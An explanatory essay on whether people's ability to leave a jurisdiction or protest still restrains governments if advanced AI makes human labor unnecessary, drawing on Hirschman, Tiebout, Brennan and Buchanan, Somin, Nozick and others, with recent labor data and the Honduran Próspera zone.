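# Exit, voice and competing jurisdictions as a check on governments in the AI era

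## Leaving, protesting and the leverage of labor

People who object to their government's conduct can try to change it from within, by voting, complaining, protesting or organizing, or they can leave for another jurisdiction. Social scientists call the first option voice and the second exit. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to tax and make rules, such as a municipality, a US state or a country. Both options have worked in large part because governments need people's work, the taxes on that work, and their service as soldiers. Advanced AI could end that need, which raises the question of whether people's freedom to leave would still restrain governments.

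### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) covered firms and voluntary organizations as well as governments. Hirschman asked what people do when something they rely on gets worse. Suppose a town cuts its bus service in half without lowering the local tax. One family sells its house and moves to the next town, which is exit. A second family collects signatures and speaks at council meetings, which is voice. A third could easily afford to move, but after thirty years it feels the town is its own, so it stays and joins the petition. Hirschman called this attachment loyalty, and it makes people less likely to leave and more likely to speak up.

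*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's scheme into a formal game between a citizen and a government. It uses loyalty differently from Hirschman, to mean accepting a loss and carrying on as before, as when a family pays the same tax, waits longer for the bus and says nothing. Loyal citizens in this sense need feel no affection for the government and may simply have no better option. The paper also counts voting against the incumbent, working less and moving a child to a private school as exit. For competition between governments, it is more useful to define exit narrowly, as leaving a jurisdiction or moving assets out of it in response to how it governs.

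Leaving can have two effects, which arguments about exit often confuse. A family that moves to a town with better buses benefits whatever happens in the town it left. The old town may also notice that it is losing taxpayers and restore its bus service, which helps everyone who stayed. The first effect can be called escape and the second discipline. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman, makes the same distinction, explaining that people who leave a group no longer have to put up with it or share in what it does, and that their leaving can also send a signal that changes the group.

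Escape and discipline can each occur without the other. A dissident who leaves a dictatorship has escaped even if the dictator is glad they left. A town that restores its buses because several families have talked about moving has been disciplined even though nobody has left. The number of emigrants is therefore good evidence of escape but very weak evidence of discipline. Assessing discipline requires finding out what the government did next and whether it would have done the same anyway.

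### What governments need residents for

How much leaving or protesting restrains a government depends on what the government stands to lose. A government's dependence on a resident or group is the size of its loss if they leave or stop cooperating. For most people, the largest part of that loss is their work.

The plainest case is tax. Taxes on labor are the largest source of government revenue, as Irwin, Wu and Barez note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026). Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show how much rides on this in the European Union, where most countries tax labor at a higher rate than capital. Write τ_L for the tax rate on labor income, τ_K for the rate on capital income, and s_L for labor's share of value added. The two taxes together then bring in

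τ_L · s_L + τ_K · (1 − s_L)

as a share of the economy. If automation lowers labor's share by an amount Δ, revenue falls by (τ_L − τ_K) · Δ. With rates of, say, 40 and 20 percent, a shift of five percentage points from wages to capital costs the treasury one percent of value added.

Bastani and colleagues built this arithmetic into a model of the whole economy and fitted it to data from the 27 member states. In their main scenario, machines take over an additional 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of value added, almost entirely because income has moved to the more lightly taxed side. That result assumes that public services grow with demand. If governments freeze services in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points instead, though the tax base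 still erodes.

Workers' fiscal leverage might grow for a while before it disappears. In the main version of the model, capital flows in from abroad and makes a fixed workforce more productive, so wages rise. Each worker then pays more tax than before, even though workers as a group supply a smaller share of the total, so a government would lose more from one worker's departure than it does today. However, the model does not include emigration by workers, and wages fall when its capital stock is fixed.

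Governments also need soldiers, police and tax officials to carry out their orders, and these people can stall, refuse or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) on how AI could erode human influence without any sudden takeover, describes two restraints that follow from this. The first is that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its forces, since those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The second is that individual soldiers and officials use discretion, and can choose to disobey. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Ordinary administration also relies on the public's cooperation, since most tax collection works through people complying without being forced.

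The strike is a third source of leverage, with features of both exit and voice. Strikers withdraw their work, as emigrants do, but they stay where they are and demand something. Many people who could never emigrate can strike, because strikers need no visa and no second country willing to take them in. A strike is powerful to the extent that the undone work harms the employer. An employer, including a government whose clerks or railway workers have walked out, can wait if it has a ready substitute for the strikers.

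### The argument that AI removes this leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these restraints at once. They distinguish explicit controls that keep large institutions roughly in line with people's interests, such as elections and consumer choice, from implicit ones that arise because institutions depend on people. An economy or state that cannot run without human labor and thought has to keep people able to work and think. This implicit control is easy to overlook because every known society has had it. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

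If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come from the profits those systems earn, and a state would gain less from a healthy and educated population. Automated surveillance and weapons would also reduce the need for willing soldiers and police. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictator with a loyal force of drones and robots would not need the coalition of supporters that dictators now rely on to run the state and put down revolts. Voice would weaken because the government would lose less when people stopped cooperating and would be better able to detect a protest and stop it before it grew. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government would face weaker consequences for depriving them of real influence.

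They compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes on its residents' work. Its rulers have less reason to answer to the population and can use the income to keep elites and the army loyal.

Redistribution is the obvious remedy, but it has a drawback. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people may live well, but they depend on a state that relies much less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a shift of leverage from citizens to the state. If the income is paid only to residents, people also have more to lose by leaving. Irwin and colleagues, who propose a tax on the use of AI models, conclude that governments should pass such laws while they still have reasons to look after their citizens.

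Competition between states could make workers dispensable, even though it is supposed to make governments treat them well. A country that keeps humans in its army and ministries may fall behind one that automates them, so each country has reason to automate whether or not its rulers want to be rid of their people.

The argument applies both to exit as a way to discipline governments and to exit as a way to escape them. A town that lives on the taxes of a data center may not miss a family that moves away because of the buses, so the threat of leaving would put less pressure on its government. The family is still better off in the next town, but moving to another country depends on being admitted. Countries admit foreigners partly because they want their labor, and if no country needs labor, a person who is free to leave may find no country willing to take them.

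All of this depends on AI coming to do most of the work that people now do, including physical work and the work of soldiers and officials, and the argument gives no date for that. Even then, governments that need people less might not treat them worse. Elected politicians would still want votes. Courts, habits and convictions may outlast the conditions that produced them, and rich societies already spend heavily on people who will never work again, such as the very old. The argument does establish that one reason for governments to behave well could disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a plausible account of how much that reason has mattered historically, compared with the others, but does not measure it.

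### How far this has gone

By late 2026 the labor market showed little sign of AI replacing workers outside one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked the payrolls of a fixed set of US firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, through June 2026. Total employment at these firms had risen by about 6 percent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it had risen by about 4 percent.

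Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent over the same period, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. It narrows when they account for education, employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had begun to diverge somewhat before generative AI arrived, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data.

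The national figures are consistent with this. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*), although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. The low rate somewhat overstates the strength of the labor market. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) attributes the month's fall in unemployment to people leaving the labor market, and reports that the workforce had shrunk by a million in a year. A bank economist quoted by Carbonaro points to an aging population and lower immigration. A country that is running short of workers has, for now, more reason to keep those it has.

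So labor still has most of its leverage, and the dispute is about what exit could do if that leverage were lost. There are four main views. The first is that competition for residents restrains governments, much as competition for customers restrains firms. The second is that people should be able to choose their community or found a new one, whether or not the old one improves. The third is that exit restrains a government only if it needs the person leaving. The fourth is that departures weaken the protest of those who stay. These views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: whether decentralized government has been more restrained, who moves and why, whose interests mobile capital serves, whether wealth and AI assets can leave with their owners, whether states can block departure or cooperate against it, and whether any higher authority could guarantee the right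 to leave.

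## The view that competition for residents restrains governments

According to this view, a town that charges high taxes for poor services loses residents to the next town, just as a shop that charges high prices for poor goods loses customers to the shop across the street. The prospect of losing residents is supposed to make governments behave better, which would benefit people who never move as well as those who do.

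### Tiebout's towns

The theory began as an answer to a problem with public goods, such as parks and police protection, which everyone in a place shares. If a government taxes people according to what they say a park is worth to them, each person has reason to name a low figure and enjoy the park anyway. Economists in the 1950s concluded that no market could reveal how much public spending people wanted. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national spending but argued that local spending is different, because people can choose among towns. A family moving to the suburbs compares schools, beaches, roads and taxes, and its choice shows what it wants and what it will pay. Local spending was also large, at about $17 billion on goods and services in the US in 1954, compared with about $15 billion in federal spending outside defense.

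Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they move to the community that suits them best.
2. They know how taxes and services differ between communities.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. No job ties anyone to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives "on dividend income."
5. One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbors.
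6. Each community has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract people, those above it try to shed them, and those that have reached it try to stay there.

The sixth assumption depends on a town having some resource it cannot expand, such as the beach in Tiebout's example. If 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, it cannot double its population, because 26,000 people would want 1,000 yards.

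Under these assumptions, each town offers a set package of taxes and services, and people who dislike their town's package move to one they prefer. They leave towns that are too big for towns that are too small, until nobody can do better by moving. Each town then holds people who want roughly what it provides, a result economists call Tiebout sorting. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person comes to an ideal package. Moving costs make the match worse. If lifeguards everywhere win a raise, taxes go up in beach towns, but a resident who rarely swims will move inland only if the tax savings outweigh the cost of moving.

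Very little of this disciplines governments by making them behave better. Tiebout's towns do not adapt to their residents, and the successful ones are those that people choose. The exception is a footnote in which Tiebout predicts that a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar towns will lose the job. Tiebout suspected that city managers face more of this pressure than managers of private firms, because the public hates paying taxes and can easily look up what other towns spend.

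The assumption about jobs was a poor fit for 1956, when most people had to live near their work. It would fit a world without work much better, because people living on dividends could choose a town solely for its schools or police. But they would need income they could keep when they moved, such as dividends from shares, rather than a state payment reserved for residents.

### A government that wants all the revenue it can get

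Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), consider a government with much worse motives, which they call Leviathan. It tries to collect as much as it can beyond what it has to spend on the public. With revenue R and spending on public services G, its surplus is S = R − G. If it must spend a fixed share a of its revenue on services, then S = (1 − a)R, so it maximizes its surplus by maximizing revenue. A constitution can restrain such a government by limiting its taxes, and Brennan and Buchanan argue that free movement can do part of the same job.

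A standard formula from tax theory shows how. Let t be the tax rate and B the tax base when there is no tax. Suppose the base shrinks as the rate rises, in proportion to (1 − t)^e. The number e measures how strongly the base responds: when the share that people keep after tax falls by one percent, the base falls by about e percent. Revenue is then

R = t · B · (1 − t)^e

Revenue peaks where a slightly higher rate gains as much from the remaining base as it loses from the shrinking one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

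(1 − t)^e − e · t · (1 − t)^(e − 1) = 0

Dividing through by (1 − t)^(e − 1) leaves 1 − t = e · t, so the revenue-maximizing rate is

t* = 1 / (1 + e)

| Responsiveness of the base (e) | Revenue-maximizing rate | Revenue, as a share of the untaxed base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% |

People can shrink the tax base by working less or hiding income, but leaving is the response that matters here. The easier it is to leave, the larger e becomes, and even a thoroughly greedy government will choose a low rate. In the limit, where moving costs nothing and nobody minds where they live, Leviathan gets no surplus, because any government that took more than its services were worth would lose all its residents to one that didn't.

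Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that real places fall short of that limit. A government with sunny beaches or oil can take more from its residents, because they would give up something valuable by leaving, while a place with nothing special to offer has to treat people well. Distance also matters. Someone may hardly care which of two neighboring Florida counties she lives in but care a great deal about staying in Florida, so she can easily escape a county tax but probably not a state tax.

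The same reasoning explains why governments would like to stop competing. One town acting alone faces a large e because its residents can go next door, but e is small for all the towns together, since residents who move between them still pay the common rate. Brennan and Buchanan therefore expect local governments to seek a uniform tax that the central government collects and returns as grants, with smaller grants for any town that taxes less than the rest. They regard such revenue sharing as a cartel, and one reason they want many small governments is that a larger number makes a cartel harder to organize. They would also put the strictest constitutional tax limits on the central government, because people can rarely escape it by moving.

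Competition can also restrain governments too much. Brennan and Buchanan consider a public good that benefits the whole country no matter who pays for it. If the states had to provide it and moving were costless, people would leave any state that taxed them for it and still enjoy the benefit from a state that did not, so no state would provide it. Brennan and Buchanan accept this but argue that the loss might still be smaller than what a central Leviathan would take, though they add that theory alone is not enough to determine which is worse.

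Brennan and Buchanan therefore predict that government will be smaller, other things equal, where taxing and spending are more decentralized. Economists call this the Leviathan hypothesis and have tested it on real governments. Brennan and Buchanan themselves offer only what they call a casual test, observing that local governments do not raise property taxes to the revenue-maximizing level. Mobility could explain that, but so could voters' dislike of property taxes. The formula also covers less than the theory's broader claims. It describes a limit on how much a government can take in tax. It does not cover censorship or police violence unless these also drive taxpayers away, and it does not apply to a government that does not need taxpayers.

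### A few movers protecting everyone else

Most people do not want to leave home over a tax increase, and Buchanan (1996) argues in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* that they do not need to, because a small number of people who are close to leaving can protect those who would never consider it. Similarly, a few shoppers who compare prices keep a supermarket cheap for everyone else. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, applies the same idea to towns and emphasizes the role of the minority of residents who are well informed and ready to move.

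Competition for residents can restrain a government even if few of them would leave. Suppose a town has 10,000 households that each pay $5,000 a year in taxes, and the council wants another $100 from each. If 500 households would leave in response, the town would gain $950,000 from those who stay and lose $2.5 million from those who go. Leaving aside any savings on services, the increase loses money once about 2 percent of households would leave. If that risk deters the council, the other 98 percent benefit without having to move.

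This works only if the council has to charge every household the same. If it can tell which 500 households are ready to leave, it can exempt them, charge the other 9,500 the extra $100, and keep the $950,000. The threat of leaving then protects only the households that would move.

National governments already do something close to this. A policy brief by the OECD (2024), an organization of mostly rich countries, found that at least 24 of its members offered tax relief to chosen groups of newcomers or returning citizens, up from 16 in 2010. In Denmark, researchers and highly paid employees recruited from abroad paid an effective rate of 32.84 percent for up to seven years, while other residents paid as much as 52.07 percent. Euronews (2025) reported in May 2025 that wealthy people who moved to Italy could pay a fixed €200,000 a year on all their foreign income. Most of these schemes require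 several years of earlier residence abroad, nine of the previous ten in Italy's case, so people who have stayed in the country cannot claim the relief. The relief also ends after three to fifteen years, by which time many newcomers will have settled. The EU Tax Observatory (2021), a research group, described the spread of such schemes in Europe as a new and harmful form of tax competition.

These schemes weaken Buchanan's argument but don't refute it. A Danish engineer who pays the full rate and would emigrate if it rose still helps to hold it down for her neighbors. But Denmark can now attract a foreign engineer without lowering the tax on Danish ones, so competition for newcomers does little for existing residents. A tax office that could predict which residents were about to leave could offer them private discounts too, and the people who would never move would then have no protection.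 A rule that people with equal incomes pay equal tax would restore that protection, provided the government could not change the rule.

The protection also covers only what people who leave and people who stay both want. If the people most ready to leave are wealthy, their departure will worry a government much more when it plans to raise the top tax rate than when it plans to close a public clinic.

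Buchanan describes a second way that rival governments help people who stay, which he calls virtual exit. People who cannot leave can still see how others live. He thinks that what Eastern Europeans saw of the West, partly on television, helped bring about the revolutions of 1989 to 1991, and that communist governments would have been much safer if all of Europe had been communist. The comparison with neighboring countries gave people grounds for protest, so they restrained their governments through voice rather than exit.

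### Voting with one's feet

The legal scholar Ilya Somin also wants governments to compete, but his main argument does not depend on competition. *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (Somin 2014) compares voting at the ballot box with choosing where to live, which he calls foot voting. A ballot in a US presidential election has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, whereas a person who chooses a state to live in can nearly always live there. Somin points out that nobody would say a person had religious freedom if she had a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing her own religion. He argues that even if governments set their policies at random, people could still choose the ones they liked.

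The odds also affect how much people learn. Since one ballot almost never matters, staying ignorant is rational, and in a 2006 poll only 42 percent of Americans could name the three branches of their federal government. Somin's essay *Strengthen Democracy by Empowering People to Vote with their Feet* (2026) suggests that most people research a new television more carefully than a candidate, because they will get the television they choose. His best historical case is the roughly one million Black Americans who left the South between 1880 and 1920. Many had little schooling, and southern governments often tried to keep them uninformed, but they learned that life was better in the North and moved there.

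Somin's odds don't account for how much good a decisive vote would do. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that in an election with n voters and an uncertain result, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than 1/n. If the better result would benefit each of n people by b, a 1/n chance of bringing it about has an expected total benefit of about b. Voting can therefore be well worth the effort for someone who cares about other people, although it gives her very little control over her own circumstances.

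The comparison also shifts between two questions, how much control a person has over where she lives and how much influence she has over governments. A foot voter decides where she will live but not what either government does, and losing one household affects a large state about as little as one ballot does. Moving still has one advantage over voting as a way to discipline governments, because every taxpayer who leaves reduces revenue a little, while votes that fall short of a majority may change nothing.

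Critics object that moving is hard, because people must pay for the move and, more importantly, leave jobs, friends and family. Somin replies that Americans move a good deal anyway, and that households with incomes under $5,000 a year were twice as likely as the population as a whole to move between states, partly because they own little that they cannot take with them. He also counts moves for work, since taxes and regulation affect where the jobs are. This is fair up to a point, but a person who moves for a job has not necessarily judged the government there. Somin would make moving easier by ending zoning rules that keep housing scarce where people want to live, and by handing more services to private planned communities, which people can switch between without going far. He concedes that land cannot move at all. A state may even harm landowners to attract a mobile firm, as when it takes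 people's property and transfers it to a company like General Motors.

Others worry that if the residents best able to improve a town are the first to leave, those left behind may have bad services and fewer taxpayers to fund them. In *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Somin answers that this happens only when three conditions all hold. The people who leave could have forced a reform that the others could not, they chose to leave even though they would probably have succeeded, and the others cannot leave. He thinks the first two are unlikely to occur together, since people who can get what they want at home have little reason to move. Even when all three hold, he thinks the threat of lost revenue can push a government to reform, and he cites studies in which public schools improved after parents received vouchers for private ones. In an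 interview about his book *Free to Move* (2020), he adds that the better remedy is often to make it possible for the people left behind to leave too, and that nobody's labor or taxes belong to their neighbors.

Somin's own account of voting shows why the reply about the first two conditions is weaker than it looks. Two hundred families might be able to rescue a school if they all stayed and fought for it, but no single family can. Each family therefore does better by leaving, and the group that could have rescued the school breaks up as they go.

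### When every competitor is equally bad

Hirschman saw a further problem that can arise even when moving is easy. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he imagined several firms whose products all have the same fault. Disappointed customers switch from one firm to another, but each firm gains about as many as it loses, so its revenue doesn't fall and it has no reason to fix the fault. Hirschman thought such competition could work like collusion, even without any agreement among the firms, because it keeps customers looking for a better product that does not exist. If there were only one seller, they might join together to complain instead.

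Towns can end up in the same position. If three neighboring towns have equally brutal police, and each loses a hundred angry families a year to the other two and gains a hundred from them, all three budgets stay level, and the angry families move away before they have complained to any one council for long.

Defenders of competition answer that there should be more jurisdictions and that they should differ more. If each jurisdiction independently has a one in ten chance of being free of some fault, the chance that at least one is free of it is 27 percent with three jurisdictions and 88 percent with twenty. Somin argues in *Of Parties, Moving Costs, Hedgehogs, and Foxes* (2013) that there is room for many more, since Denmark, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore are among the best-governed countries and are smaller than many US states.

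The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Twenty towns that copy one another's policing, or that all answer to the same state law, offer little more choice than one. Competition can even cause the shared fault. If every country automates its army and ministries because its rivals are doing so, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people who object will find the same thing wherever they go.

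A single good jurisdiction also puts little pressure on bad ones nearby if it has no room for more residents. Tiebout's beach town stops growing at 13,000 people and uses zoning to keep others out, so those it turns away have to settle for their next choice. The standard answer, given by the economist Thomas Nechyba in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2007), is that new jurisdictions may form to serve people whom the existing ones serve badly, as new firms do. But jurisdictions are harder to start than firms, because they need territory and existing states already claim nearly all habitable land.

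## The view that people should choose or found their own community

Somin wants people to be able to move between existing governments. Some writers go further and think people should be able to choose a government as they choose a church, or found a new one with others who agree with them. They value this mainly as a way to escape a government rather than to discipline it. Their main difficulty is finding land, and one way around this is to separate government from territory.

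### Changing governments without moving house

In *Panarchy* (1860), the Belgian botanist and economist Paul-Émile de Puydt proposed letting people change governments without moving. He thought that moving everyone to a country that suited their politics would cost more than all the wealth in the world. Each district would have a Bureau of Political Membership, which would send every citizen a form for choosing a kind of government. A monarchist and a republican on the same street would then obey different laws and pay taxes to different treasuries. A republican who grew tired of his government could go back to the bureau, pay a small fee and transfer to the monarchy. De Puydt suggested a minimum term of about a year, so that sudden departures would not bankrupt a government.

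Under de Puydt's proposal, any group with a program, a budget and enough members to cover its costs could register a new government. A group too small to pay for one would have to join an existing government while it looked for recruits. He cited religion as a precedent, because people who had once killed each other over doctrine now lived peacefully under the same laws. He expected competition for members to make governments cheaper and better, so he hoped the system would discipline governments as well as let people escape them. Free-market economists liked the idea. Gustave de Molinari had proposed competing suppliers of security in 1849, and a journal he edited gave de Puydt's essay a very favorable review, according to History News Network's *Panarchical Panegyric* (2013).

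Registration works best for laws that can apply to a person anywhere, such as those on marriage, pensions and income tax, and badly for laws about places. If one neighbor's government allows a tannery and the next neighbor's forbids it, somebody has to decide for the whole street. De Puydt left such shared interests to a common tier above the separate governments, like the federal level in the United States. But nobody could leave that tier by registering with a different government, and it would probably have to decide some of the things people most want to escape, such as how the police treat them.

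De Puydt's system would also make e, the responsiveness of the tax base in Brennan and Buchanan's formula, very large, so a government that taxed its richer members to support its poorer ones could lose the richer ones within a year. De Puydt assumed that governments would want more members because members pay taxes. He did not discuss whether a government could refuse an applicant who would cost more than she paid.

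### Nozick's imagined worlds

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks the reader to imagine a world to live in, along with the people in it. Each of those people can either stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants can do the same. Nozick uses the term "association" for a world that everyone is free to leave, and "east-berlin" for one that some people may not leave. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association they would rather join.

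Tyranny cannot be stable under these rules. If someone imagines a world in which he is absolute monarch over a thousand exploited subjects, the subjects would be better off in the same world without him, so they would all move there. More generally, a stable association cannot contain a group whose members would each do better in an association of their own, because that group would secede.

Nozick then points out that deciding whether to leave someone behind is the same as deciding whether to let him in. Let U stand for how well off the other members are. They will accept a person only if

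U(with the person) ≥ U(without the person)

so nobody can take more from an association than the others gain from having them. Competition also stops anyone from having to accept less. Suppose a doctor would be worth 100 to each of several communities. If one offers her a package that costs it 60, another gains by offering 70, and the bidding continues until the offers approach 100. The communities cannot agree to keep the price down, because the doctor can always imagine another bidder. Nozick concludes that in every stable association "each person receives his marginal contribution," meaning what the others gain from that person's membership.

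He presents this as an intuitive argument and does not prove it, and acknowledges that he has not shown that any stable association exists. He also allows exceptions. Members can make gifts, or share by some other rule, such as equal division, as long as everyone accepts it, since anyone who objected would leave. A person can also get more out of a community than its other members give up for her, because she may benefit greatly from living among them without their giving up anything.

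The result is bleak for people whose labor adds nothing. They could still contribute their property and the pleasure others take in their company. If AI did all the work, many communities would welcome a woman who could bring valuable shares with her, and a man with close friends would have a place among them. Someone with neither would get no offers, because even a modest home uses land and services that the other members could keep for themselves. Free movement prevents communities from exploiting people who have something to offer, but it guarantees nothing to people without work, property or friends. A community that shared equally could support them only while the members who could do better elsewhere chose to stay.

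Nozick notes that people who contribute little to one world would probably leave for another where they could contribute more. The closest real equivalent might be a community that banned AI labor, so that its members' work was valuable to one another again. It would need land and enough people willing to be poorer than their neighbors. Its members would then have the leverage over one another that workers have today.

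Nozick's practical proposal, which he calls the framework, is a society of many communities that people can join if admitted, leave, or start themselves. He argues that people are too different for one way of life to suit them all, and that nobody knows enough to design the best society in advance, so it is better to let people try many kinds of community and abandon the ones that fail. This case does not depend entirely on bargaining power, because someone living on a pension or on dividends from AI companies can take part in the experiment as well as a worker can, if a community will admit them.

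Communities within the framework need not be liberal. A kibbutz could require everyone who stays to share equally, even if it could easily exempt those who object. Nozick recognizes that "leave if you don't like it" is hard on someone who has spent most of her life in a community that then changes. He suggests that people could join under a contract that compensates them if the community departs from its original character, and they could use the money to move.

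### Who enforces the right to leave

Nozick expects that some communities would try to stop members from leaving by keeping them ignorant of the alternatives. He would have a central authority enforce the framework, mainly by preventing communities from invading one another, but he leaves the authority's design open. He also raises some hard cases without settling them, such as a member who wants to leave after the community has paid for their education in return for a promise to work there. He thinks children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but recognizes that their parents may have moved to a community precisely to shield them from that knowledge.

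The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks much less of the state. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Communities may not hold people who want to leave, but nobody has to make leaving easy or prepare people for life elsewhere. He thinks a person can be free to leave even if she would lose her home and family. He also accepts that some communities will give children little schooling, because he distrusts any authority with the power to decide which upbringings are acceptable. Susan Moller Okin, another political theorist, had already objected to this line of argument in 2002, pointing out that a girl who has married young and learned little about the outside world may have no realistic way to leave.

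In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A central government called UniGov stops the colonies from attacking or polluting one another, and it protects those that want to keep out foreign media. Anyone who wants to leave an island can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them. It also enforces strict laws on raising children. Every child takes a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them.

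Alexander's scheme also gives people who leave somewhere to go, because UniGov's capital admits everyone. Under Nozick's framework, a person could be free to leave her community and find that no other would take her. For people whose labor is worth nothing, a guaranteed destination could matter more than free travel. Of the three writers, Alexander does the most for people who want to leave, but he also gives the central government an army, a tax system and a presence in every classroom. Nobody could leave UniGov without leaving the archipelago, and whether such a world authority could be built and kept honest is a separate question.

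Alexander also expects the free tickets to push the islands to treat their residents better. He suggests that oppressive factory owners would start allowing unions once their workers had left for the factory down the road. This would work only if the owners needed workers. If machines ran the factories, the workers could still leave, but the owners would have no reason to change.

Alexander concedes that the real world has no empty archipelago and recommends subcultures and online communities as a partial substitute. These resemble de Puydt's registers, since people can join them from home, and they have the same limits. A person can choose which moderators decide what she reads, but the government where she lives still taxes and polices her.

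### Life after advanced AI

These ideas have returned in writing about what society should look like after advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate state of society that is on course for a very good future, without anyone having to decide yet what that future is. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, traces the concept to Nozick, because MacAskill wants many moral outlooks to flourish in a viatopia. The resemblance is only partial, because a society could keep its long-term options open without giving each person the right to leave a community.

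Ramsahoye writes about "meta-utopia," a world of many communities like the one Nozick described. He thinks it is close to a consensus ideal among writers on AI alignment and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He classifies possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas move between them.

| | Easy movement | Little or no movement |
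|---|---|---|
| **Cultures persist** | Meta-utopia | Sealed communities |
| **Cultures dissolve** | One culture takes over | Lasting stagnation |

The sealed community, which Ramsahoye calls "meta-dystopian enclosure," is the danger that bears most directly on exit. It can begin as self-defense. If AI makes propaganda far more persuasive, a small community may reasonably fear that a larger culture will absorb it, and may use AI to screen what its members read and whom they meet. But this screening also keeps members from learning about other places and makes it harder to leave. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the study's section on this trade-off, considers it an open question whether communities could block hostile influence without shutting their members in.

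At the extreme, a government might shape its people's minds so that they never want to leave. Nozick's thought experiment faced a version of this problem, because someone could imagine a world of people who wanted only to be his slaves and would never use their right to leave. Nozick ruled such worlds out. A real government with the technology to shape what people want would not be bound by that rule, and the absence of emigrants would then be no evidence that it treated its people well.

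Ramsahoye does not estimate how likely any of these futures is. He thinks the present world is closer to the sealed kind than to meta-utopia, because borders restrict movement and there is no new territory on which to found a society. He suggests that the closest thing to founding one is creating a charter city, a new city with its own laws inside an existing country.

### Open territory at sea, in space and in Honduras

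The high seas belong to no state, so some people have proposed settling them permanently on floating platforms called seasteads. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state the exclusive right to authorize artificial islands within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Farther out, a platform has no territorial waters of its own, and a ship needs a country's flag to be protected from interference. In 2019 an American man and his Thai partner lived briefly on a small platform just beyond Thailand's 12-mile territorial waters. Thai authorities called it a threat to national sovereignty, and the navy towed it away.

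Space offers more room but no clearer route to independence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or any planet. It also makes them responsible for what their companies do there, and the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. A settlement on Mars launched by a US company would therefore start under US law. Its residents would also find it unusually hard to leave, since they would depend on whoever controlled the air supply and the ships home.

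On land, founders need a state to grant them some of its authority. Honduras did this through special zones called ZEDEs. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, describes them as territories that foreign companies can run with their own rules, courts and taxes. The best known is Próspera, on the island of Roatán, which has backing from Silicon Valley investors. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera continued to operate and sought $10.7 billion from Honduras in international arbitration, which was still under way in June 2026, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026).

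Since then the Honduran state has tried to reassure investors while challenging Próspera. To attract foreign investment, it rejoined ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, on August 16 after almost two years away, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). In September Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* that the state attorney's office, which had been considering talks with the zone, objected that the appointment had no basis in Honduran law. Within days the office filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026) in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*.

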